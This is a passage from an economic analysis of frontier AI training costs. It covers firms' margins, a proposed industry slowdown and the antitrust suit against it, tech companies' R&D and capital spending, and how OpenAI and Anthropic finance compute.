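If each firm has to spend 4 on training, three firms make a profit, but a fourth would push everyone's gross profit below the cost of training. The expense of training therefore keeps margins up by keeping competitors out. Amodei pointed out that cloud computing works like this, with three or four large suppliers, even though their services are much more alike than AI models are.

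Patel objected that the quality of the alternative limits a firm's margin. If customers could get an equally good open-weight model for $1.50, none of the three firms could charge $3.25, and their margin would fall to 33%. If their own models were worth $1 more to customers than the open-weight model, they could charge $2.50 and keep a margin of 60%. A firm adds that extra dollar of value by training, and has to keep training to maintain it as the alternative improves. Patel thought a firm that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin.

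Amodei answered that the cost of training must eventually level off, because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows by 10% or 20%. Each firm would then spend about as much on the next model as on the last and keep what was left as profit. He conceded that if AI models could build other models by themselves, that ability might spread to everyone.

Patel's argument fits present conditions better than Amodei's. High entry costs protect cloud companies because a competitor has to build its own data centres, whereas a follower in AI can train on the answers from the leader's model. Businesses still pay about five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, so the margins Amodei describes exist, but all the firms earning them are still training new models.

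### Agreeing to slow down

In the first version of the example, an agreement to wait would raise each firm's profit from $4 billion to $12 billion. Each could then make another $3 billion by secretly breaking the agreement, so the firms would need a way to check on each other.

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested a slowdown. Its condition was that its global peers agree and that there be some means of enforcement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The July statement by employees asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

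On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could verify any commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but not to slowing down alone. This fits the payoff table, because a firm loses much more by falling behind than by admitting evaluators.

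Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", since antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably, and Altman added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

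Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They allege that the companies made an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, which would break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of all paying subscribers. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

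The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to an agreement to do so because it deprives customers of the better models that competition would have produced. The payoff table supports part of their case. Waiting together saves the two firms $16 billion and leaves customers with the old model for two years, so the firms would have a motive to agree even if AI posed no danger. This motive doesn't mean the danger is invented, and the subscribers don't allege in their complaint that it is.

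Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

Firms can cooperate on safety without agreeing on pace. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. Lawfare suggests that Congress could pass a law protecting such work, or that regulators could promise to weigh its benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Either change would help with joint testing, but an agreement to delay the release of better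 models would be much harder to defend.

The companies are unlikely to get their exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, and President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord leaves the companies' incentive to spend unchanged.

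*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. A law could bind every American developer without any agreement between them, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad, some of which publish open-weight models. If the two firms in the example lost 41% of their share to such models each year, the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate, each firm's profit from waiting together would fall from $12 billion to about $7.4 billion. That is still more than the $4 billion each makes by racing, but the drop gives each firm a stronger reason to break the agreement to wait.

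## How far do existing R&D budgets reach?

Shulman expected the largest technology companies to pay for training runs ten times larger from their R&D budgets. He told Patel that a hundred billion dollars was "the existing R&D budgets spread over multiple years".

The table compares those budgets with the latest ones. The figures come from company filings, including those of Alphabet, Meta (2026) and Microsoft. Edgar.tools lists Alphabet's figure for 2022. The latest year is 2025, except for Microsoft, whose fiscal year ended in June 2026.

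| Firm | R&D expense, fiscal 2022 | R&D expense, latest year | $1 billion run as share of latest | $10 billion run | $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $39.5 billion | $61.1 billion | 1.6% | 16% | 164% |
| Amazon (broader category) | $73.2 billion | $108.5 billion | 0.9% | 9% | 92% |
| Meta | $35.3 billion | $57.4 billion | 1.7% | 17% | 174% |
| Microsoft | $24.5 billion | $35.6 billion | 2.8% | 28% | 281% |

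Amazon's figures aren't really comparable with the others. It reports R&D only within a category now called "technology and infrastructure", which also covers running its online stores and the servers, rent and electricity behind its cloud business, AWS. Amazon says in *SEGMENT INFORMATION* that it allocates most of the infrastructure cost to AWS based on usage, so much of the $108.5 billion is the cost of serving customers.

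Shulman was right about the billion-dollar run, which would have taken about 4% of Microsoft's R&D budget in 2022 and a smaller share at the other three firms. But adding experiments in the same proportion as OpenAI did in 2024 would bring the total to about $10.4 billion, or 17% of Alphabet's latest R&D budget and 29% of Microsoft's.

His arithmetic for $100 billion also works, but only if the firm spends its entire R&D budget on one model for one and a half to three years. Most of that budget already pays the people who maintain products such as Windows, Android and Instagram, and a firm that stopped paying them would damage the business that funds the run. If Alphabet set aside a fifth of its 2025 R&D budget each year, it would need about eight years to save $100 billion.

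Alphabet's accounts give a better idea of how much it spends on models like Gemini. The costs it leaves out of its divisions' results came to $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. They consist mainly of shared AI research, which, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, includes pay and the use of infrastructure to develop its general models. A $10 billion run would equal about 60% of the 2025 total, and a $100 billion run would be about six times as large as that total. The total is only a rough guide because it includes some unrelated costs and leaves out the AI research that the divisions do themselves.

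R&D budgets also grow too slowly to keep up with training costs. Alphabet's grew by about 16% a year from 2022 to 2025, while the cost of training leading models has grown 3.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the successors to a run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost more than Alphabet's whole R&D budget in a little under four years.

### How a cluster stays out of the R&D budget

Firms nevertheless buy clusters that cost more than their annual R&D expense. They can do so because accountants spread the cost of a long-lived asset over the years it is used.

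A firm deducts salaries and rented compute from its profit in the period when it uses them. If it buys chips and buildings, the price counts as capital expenditure, and the firm deducts part of it each year as depreciation. The depreciation counts as R&D expense if researchers use the equipment and as cost of revenue if customers do. Microsoft's R&D expense includes both "AI training and other infrastructure costs" and the depreciation of research equipment. Alphabet's cost of revenue includes depreciation on its technical infrastructure, according to its *FAQs and General Information*.

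Suppose a firm builds a $50 billion campus and uses half of it for research and half for customers. During construction, the firm spends $50 billion, more than Microsoft's entire R&D expense for the year, but its own R&D expense doesn't change. Once the campus opens, the firm spreads the cost evenly over five and a half years, the life that Meta has assumed for its servers since 2025. Depreciation comes to $9.1 billion a year, and R&D expense rises by half of that, $4.5 billion. Buildings last longer than servers, which would lower the yearly charge.

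If the firm rented the research half at $2 per chip-hour, its R&D expense would rise by $8.8 billion a year. The rent is higher partly because it also covers electricity, maintenance and the owner's profit. A firm that moves from renting to owning can therefore report lower R&D expense while spending far more cash.

Shulman's "spread over multiple years" is accurate for reported expenses. A $100 billion campus would add about $18 billion a year to expenses, and $9 billion of that would count as R&D if researchers used half the campus. Alphabet could report that without much strain, but it would have to pay its suppliers long before it recorded most of the expense.

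Alphabet's figures show a long delay between buying equipment and depreciating it. In 2025 its capital expenditure was $91.4 billion, but its depreciation was only $21.1 billion because much of the equipment was new or not yet in service. Depreciation rose by $5.8 billion from the year before, and $2.4 billion of that increase counted as R&D expense.

The yearly charge also depends on how long a firm assumes its equipment will last. When Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, it expected the change to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, though it paid no less for the servers. Spreading the cost evenly over that period also understates how much value new chips lose early on, because it charges 18% of the price in the first year, whereas chips lose about 28% of their value in a year at the rate Cottier and colleagues used.

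Since July 2025, US tax law has let firms deduct domestic research costs immediately and deduct the cost of eligible equipment much faster than they depreciate it in their accounts. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting $50 billion at once would cut a firm's first-year tax by up to $10.5 billion. The firm cannot take those deductions again in later years, so the saving is closer to an interest-free loan than a subsidy.

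### The money is in capital expenditure

A firm's cash is a better guide than its R&D budget to the size of cluster it can buy. In the table, cash from operations is what the firm had after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes, so most R&D expense has already been deducted. The last column subtracts capital expenditure to give approximate free cash flow.

| Firm and year | R&D expense | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Cash left over |
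|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $61.1 billion | $91.4 billion | $164.7 billion | $73.3 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | $108.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $139.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | $57.4 billion | $72.2 billion | $115.8 billion | $43.6 billion |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $35.6 billion | about $116 billion | $182.9 billion | about $67 billion |

All four firms generated more than $100 billion in a single year. Any of them could have paid for a $100 billion campus without drawing on its R&D budget, provided it built almost nothing else. Shulman based his conclusion about what these firms could afford on the wrong part of their accounts, but the conclusion was, if anything, too cautious.

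Spending has since risen much further. The research firm TrendForce tracks nine cloud companies: the four above, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In May 2026, it expected them to spend $830 billion that year (TrendForce, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, 2026). By August it had raised its forecast to $886.7 billion, nearly 90% of it from the five North American firms (Evertiq, *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*, 2026). In October it raised the forecast again to $957 billion, 106% more than in 2025, and predicted a further 60% rise to over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

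At that rate, the nine firms could together build nine $100 billion campuses in 2026. The $1 trillion campus needed for a $100 billion final training run would cost slightly more than the firms' total combined spending this year.

Some of the increase buys no extra compute. Microsoft's outlook for capital expenditure in May was $190 billion, of which TrendForce attributed about $25 billion to more expensive components. The main problem is memory chips, which TrendForce expects to take 47% of large cloud firms' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, partly because of higher prices, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). The 2027 share looks too high, because it would put the nine firms' memory bill at just over $1 trillion. That is close to the revenue TrendForce forecasts for the world's server market, and that revenue also has to cover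 processors. But even if memory's share were much smaller, a 60% larger budget would buy considerably less than 60% more computing.

### How much of it is for training?

No firm publishes how it divides its capital expenditure between training and serving customers. TrendForce's forecasts put an upper limit on how much of the nine firms' spending goes on AI hardware. TrendForce expects AI servers to bring in about $479 billion worldwide in 2026, half of what the nine firms are spending. The rest goes on buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

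Company accounts give some indication of who uses the equipment. In the year to June 2026, the cost of revenue in Microsoft's main cloud division rose by $17.7 billion, which the company attributed to AI infrastructure for customers. The company's R&D expense rose by $3.1 billion, including pay and losses in its Xbox business. Microsoft's own research therefore accounts for at most 15% of the combined increase. At Alphabet, which trains its own leading models, R&D accounted for about 40% of the rise in depreciation.

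If the nine firms spent between 15% and 40% of their capital expenditure on their own research, that would come to between $140 billion and $380 billion in 2026. This range is crude because depreciation reflects equipment bought in earlier years, and two firms may not be typical. The range also covers all research, of which final runs are only a small part.

Chips that serve a cloud firm's customers can also be used for training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from the cloud firms, and when they train a model on them, the owner records the depreciation as a cost of revenue. The share of hardware that trains models is therefore higher than the cloud firms' own R&D suggests, but the customer pays for the additional training. The owner has promised those chips to the customer and can't simply take them back for a run of its own.

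### What gives way inside the firm

So far the spending has mostly reduced the cash these firms have left over. Meta is the clearest example because it has no large cloud business to help cover the cost. Its free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025. It was $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026) and minus $2.12 billion in the third (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Capital expenditure in the third quarter was $34.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026).

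Meta's third-quarter revenue rose 26%, but Meta (2026) reported that costs rose 68% and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. AI was one cause. In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) also points to billions of dollars in legal settlements.

The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't project a recovery until 2029. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* that the agency assumes revenue growth will speed up and capital expenditure will slow down from 2028. Until cash flow recovers, these firms will have to draw on savings or raise outside money. Meta's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026.

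Firms can easily cut share buybacks, which return money to shareholders and pay for nothing the firm needs. Meta spent $26.3 billion on them in 2025 but bought no shares in the last three months of the year. Alphabet spent $45.4 billion, enough for four $10 billion runs. Microsoft increased its repurchases from $13.0 billion to $16.7 billion in the year to June 2026, so it was evidently not short of cash.

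Cutting staff saves far less. Meta reduced its headcount from 78,865 at the end of 2025 to 75,472 in June 2026 and paid $1.18 billion in severance. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, the reduction saves about $1.7 billion a year, less than five days of capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate. Meta would have to cut 20,000 jobs, more than a quarter of its staff, to free $10 billion a year.

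AI has probably made research staff more expensive, too. Pay accounted for $6.9 billion of the $11.8 billion increase in Alphabet's R&D expense in 2025, nearly three times as much as depreciation, though some of that $6.9 billion came from a revaluation of Waymo employees' shares. Microsoft lists "AI talent" among the reasons its R&D expense grew.

Firms have largely kept funding their other research. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, lost $19.2 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 Meta expected a similar loss for the year. Closing the division would pay for almost two $10 billion runs a year. Meta has kept it, which suggests that the firm wasn't yet choosing between AI and its other long-term bets when it set that budget.

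### Who can afford a failed run?

A rich firm can also absorb a large loss on a disappointing project. Meta made an operating profit of $83.3 billion in 2025 even after the loss at Reality Labs.

Whether a run is worth attempting depends partly on whether the firm could survive its failure. Suppose a $10 billion run has an even chance of returning $30 billion or nothing. A firm with plenty of other income gains $20 billion or loses $10 billion, so it makes $5 billion on average and should go ahead. For a smaller firm, failure might mean bankruptcy. If its owners would then lose a business worth, say, $30 billion, they face an average loss of $5 billion. The smaller firm should turn the run down or find investors to share the risk.

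Microsoft earned $155.2 billion in operating income in the year to June 2026, so a $10 billion run that produced nothing would cost it just over three weeks' profit. The same failure would cost OpenAI a quarter's revenue. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would need more than a year to earn back $10 billion. It could survive one such failure on its cash reserves, but that money came largely from investors, who might be slower to provide more afterwards.

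A failed $100 billion campus would hurt even the largest firms. If the owner recovered $40 billion of the cost, it would still lose $60 billion, which is 39% of Microsoft's yearly operating income and 72% of Meta's in 2025. At the rate Meta was earning in the third quarter of 2026, the loss would exceed a full year of its operating income.

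## How do AI developers without such budgets pay for the next step?

OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or office software to pay for their training runs. They can reinvest what their current models earn, sell shares to investors, or borrow against their future revenue, and Anthropic has done all three.

### The accounts of a single model

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave a simplified example of a model that costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run for customers. That leaves a gross profit of $3 billion, or a profit of $2 billion after the cost of training. But in the same year the firm spends $10 billion training the next model, so it reports a loss of $7 billion.

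This example adds the cost of inference and a much larger next run to Patel's self-financing loop from 2023. The model earns a gross profit of three times its training cost, so the firm can pay for a successor up to three times as expensive without outside money. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year, as they have for leading models since 2020, the firm would be short by only $0.5 billion. If they rise tenfold a year, it needs $7 billion from investors, and the shortfall then grows tenfold a year too. The table continues Amodei's example until the firm stops increasing its spending in year 4.

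| Year | Gross profit from the current model | Spent on the next model | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | $10 billion | −$7 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $100 billion | −$70 billion |
| 4 | $300 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |

Investors put in $78 billion over three years, $70 billion of it in year 3, when the firm trained its most expensive model. The firm could repay them all in year 4. But if that model earned only as much as the one before it, the firm would have $30 billion in year 4 and still owe its investors a return on $78 billion, even though its two earlier models had succeeded.

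The example also assumes that a model ten times as expensive earns ten times as much. In Hao and Merrill's theory, that can't happen through spending alone.

### Why about half the compute goes to training

Amodei expects the losses to end when training costs level off. In the steady state he describes, a firm uses about half its compute for training and the other half for inference, and makes a profit if its gross margin is above 50%.

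The rule follows from simple arithmetic. Let x be the share of compute used for training and m the gross margin, counting only compute as a cost. Out of each dollar spent on compute, 1 − x goes to inference and brings in revenue of (1 − x)/(1 − m). Subtracting the original dollar leaves

profit per dollar of compute = (m − x) / (1 − m)

before salaries and other costs. The firm therefore makes money only if its gross margin is higher than its training share. In Amodei's example the margin is two thirds and the training share is half, so each dollar of compute earns 50 cents.

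OpenAI was far from this position in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that about 40% of its compute went to inference and the other 60% to research and training. They also cite a reported margin of 33%. On those figures, OpenAI lost about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, before salaries.

A firm could train less to make a larger profit or train more to make a better model. Amodei argues that logarithmic returns keep the share of compute used for training away from both extremes. Raising that share from 5% to 50% makes the training run ten times larger, which is a full step. Raising it from 50% to 95% makes the run only 1.9 times larger, a little over a quarter of a step, and leaves a tenth as much compute for customers. Amodei thought a firm already spending $50 billion a year on training might do better to put its next $20 billion into inference or good engineers.

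The need for outside money also limits how much of its compute a firm can use for training. If it used all of it, the firm would have no revenue, and Amodei pointed out that it then couldn't raise funds or sign deals for the next year's compute. The firm still has to do some training, or it would soon lose its customers.

Patel objected that if AI progress is as fast as Amodei believes, a firm should train more and give up its profit. Amodei's answer depends on returns staying logarithmic. If a slightly larger run could produce a model able to do a new class of work, the extra $20 billion might be worth far more than he assumes. He called 50% a stylised figure and said it would vary over time.

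### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 look very different.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −$10.9 billion | $2.46 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw. Anthropic's come from its amended stock-market filing, which replaced the preliminary 11% margin. Anthropic's revenue looks larger partly because the company counts sales through cloud partners in full.

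OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, but its total loss grew. According to Dina, it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter. In the third, costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion. If each kept growing at its third-quarter percentage rate, revenue would overtake costs after about a year. The adjusted third-quarter loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, though paying in shares uses no cash.

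The growth may not last. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, because the higher figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The Wall Street Journal reported that the annualised figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

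A year earlier Anthropic was in a similar position to OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, in December 2025 it projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, or $1.16 lost for each dollar of revenue. 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times its level a year before, while spending on compute and infrastructure rose less than fivefold, to $9.9 billion. That spending fell from about 149% of revenue to 58%.

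Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it had to buy $5 billion of compute at short notice and set aside $1.96 billion to match charitable donations. This fits Amodei's view that profit mostly reflects how well a firm has forecast demand.

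The filing's totals also give a rough check on his steady state. Anthropic earned $1.71 for each dollar it spent on compute. By the formula above, that would fit a 60% gross margin with 32% of compute going to research and training, or a 70% margin with 49%. Either would be profitable before salaries. Staying profitable depends on revenue growth, because Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's revenue growth of 47% a quarter comes to 4.7-fold a year, only slightly faster than its compute spending.

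The largest losses in the accounts have little to do with training. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing financial instruments such as notes that investors can convert into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, the notes do too, and the company records the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz gives the same explanation for a loss of about $80 billion in the first half, when Anthropic's cash flow was a positive $3.9 billion. He notes that the company has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised.

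OpenAI depends more heavily on outside money. In 2025 it had costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Cape Fear Advisors cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its adjusted losses for just two quarters of 2026 total $21 billion. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

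### Have any models repaid their cost?

In Amodei's example, the current model's gross profit covers 30% of the cost of the next one. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 gross profit of about $4.3 billion covered 29% of its estimated $15 billion in R&D spending.

The other part fits OpenAI's figures badly. His model earns three times what it cost to train the year before, but OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was less than the $5 billion it spent on R&D compute in 2024. Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-5 fell short too.

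Sevilla's team estimated that OpenAI's other operating costs used up most of GPT-5's gross profit of about $2 billion. They put spending while GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model at about $1 billion for the staff who ran its products, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration. OpenAI also reportedly owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, or $1.2 billion, which pushed it into a loss even before R&D. The estimates are uncertain, and the operating margin before the Microsoft payment could be anywhere from −30% to 10%.

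FutureSearch (2024) was more optimistic in an earlier analysis, which estimated that OpenAI made a gross margin of about 75% on sales to developers in mid-2024. It later called its conclusion about profitability too optimistic, because the analysis left out the number of tokens a model uses per question. Reasoning models use far more tokens, so answers cost more to produce even though the cost per token fell.

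Anthropic's recent results support Amodei better. If its December projection was right, its costs in 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion, including the cost of serving customers. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on compute. These totals use the first-half figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That left $14.4 billion before salaries and the cloud partners' share of sales, even though some of the compute went into later models. Even after those expenses, the models Anthropic developed in 2025 have very probably repaid their cost as a group.

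A model that fails to repay its cost can still be worth training. Sevilla's team point out that it may attract customers and investors, and that much of the research carries over to its successor. They compare AI developers with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Uber's investors could wait because its business, unlike an AI model, didn't need to be replaced every few months.

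### Borrowing against a five-year lease

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. It had nowhere near enough profit to pay for that. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traces how other companies borrowed almost all of the money.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for computing systems that are built from Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and will draw more than a gigawatt of power. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone, another investment firm, and several global banks. The borrower, AI XPV Platform, is a company set up only for this purpose. It buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the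 lenders have a claim on the racks.

Lenders might hesitate to rely on a young company whose revenue could collapse, so Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more TPUs are sold, backs most of the debt without putting up any money at the start. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and then cover what the lenders it backs are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

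| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom's promise is worth at most the gap between 5.75% and 8.5%, which is $660 million a year on $24 billion of A2 debt. Part of that gap exists because the borrower must repay the senior lenders before the junior ones.

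The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The debt never far exceeds the equipment that secures it, so the lenders would have less at risk if a stage were late or the racks faulty than if they had lent everything upfront.

A second set of loans, worth $15.2 billion, pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Each has its own project company, which borrows the money, builds the site and owns it. Fluidstack, a company that operates computing clusters, rents the finished space and sublets it to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, where the developer TeraWulf is building the data centre, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. Google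 received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for this support. The $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner debt still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because the lenders also face the risk that TeraWulf finishes late.

### Who loses if the next model disappoints

Anthropic's lease payments don't depend on how good the next model is, so its shareholders take the first loss from a bad one. If lenders charge about 6% on average and equal yearly payments clear the debt in five years, Anthropic will owe about $8.2 billion a year for the chips, or 12% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. With $131 billion in the bank, the company could keep paying for a long time.

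The lenders and Broadcom lose money only if Anthropic defaults. The table shows how they would share the loss at different sale prices for the racks if the full $34.5 billion were outstanding.

| Proceeds from the racks | Loss to junior lenders | Paid by Broadcom | Loss to senior lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | none | none |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | none |
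| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | none |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

If only Anthropic got into financial trouble, the loss would probably be small. If the racks lost 28% of their value each year, as Cottier's team assumed for chips, they would be worth about $18 billion after two years, when about $22 billion of debt would remain. The junior lenders would bear most of the $4 billion difference. If the whole industry had too many chips, the racks might sell for very little, and Broadcom would owe far more while its own sales were falling.

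Anthropic's suppliers of compute also finance it and distribute its models, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and these sales bring in over two fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's filing doesn't reveal how much it pays each of the three or earns through each, so an outsider can't easily tell how much a fall in demand for Claude would cost Google in its combined roles as seller, supplier and guarantor.

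These loans are a small part of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total. Selling shares is safer for the company than borrowing because it never has to repay shareholders. Anthropic's stock-market filing covers both new shares and shares sold by existing owners, but only the new shares raise money for the company.

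### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. The timing of Anthropic's deals is good evidence for this. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and some accepted $4.5 billion of risk without Broadcom's protection. The higher revenue since then should make lenders more willing to lend.

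But this is one developer, and its revenue grew far faster than almost anyone expected. Lenders don't yet know what happens to such a deal when revenue disappoints. The arrangement also needs the backing of a supplier with strong credit, which is hard to provide on a larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the cost of the first deal, that would take up to about $690 billion of debt. To support the same share of that debt, Broadcom would have to promise as much as $580 billion. Google also has to pay for its own expansion. In June, Epoch AI projected that combined capital expenditure at Alphabet and four other large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

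AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and the effect of the midterm elections on data-centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and on 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November level.

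Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money from shareholders. If a developer's shares lost a quarter of their value, it would have to sell a third more of them to raise the same amount. Lower share prices don't change the fixed rates on debt that lenders have already agreed to provide, and even a large rise in rates would have a limited effect on the payments for a new deal. If the average rate on $34.5 billion of debt rose from 6% to 10%, the yearly payment would rise by only 11%, from $8.2 billion to $9.1 billion, because most of each payment repays the amount borrowed.

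The greater danger is that lenders or guarantors withdraw altogether. A developer that covers its costs could then slow down and train with the compute it has. OpenAI, which in the third quarter spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, would have to cut its spending by about half to continue without new money.

Epoch AI's conclusion therefore still looks right for Anthropic's next $50 billion, less certain for OpenAI, and weaker still for a step ten times larger. AI capital expenditure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that building up compute much faster would require "dramatic economic changes". Lenders would then have to move money into data centres from much of the rest of the economy, whatever they thought of a particular developer.

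## What could justify a hundred-billion-dollar run?

A developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute can still be far from a $100 billion training run. If it divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, with half going to R&D and a tenth of that half to final runs, its final runs will cost about $5 billion a year in total.

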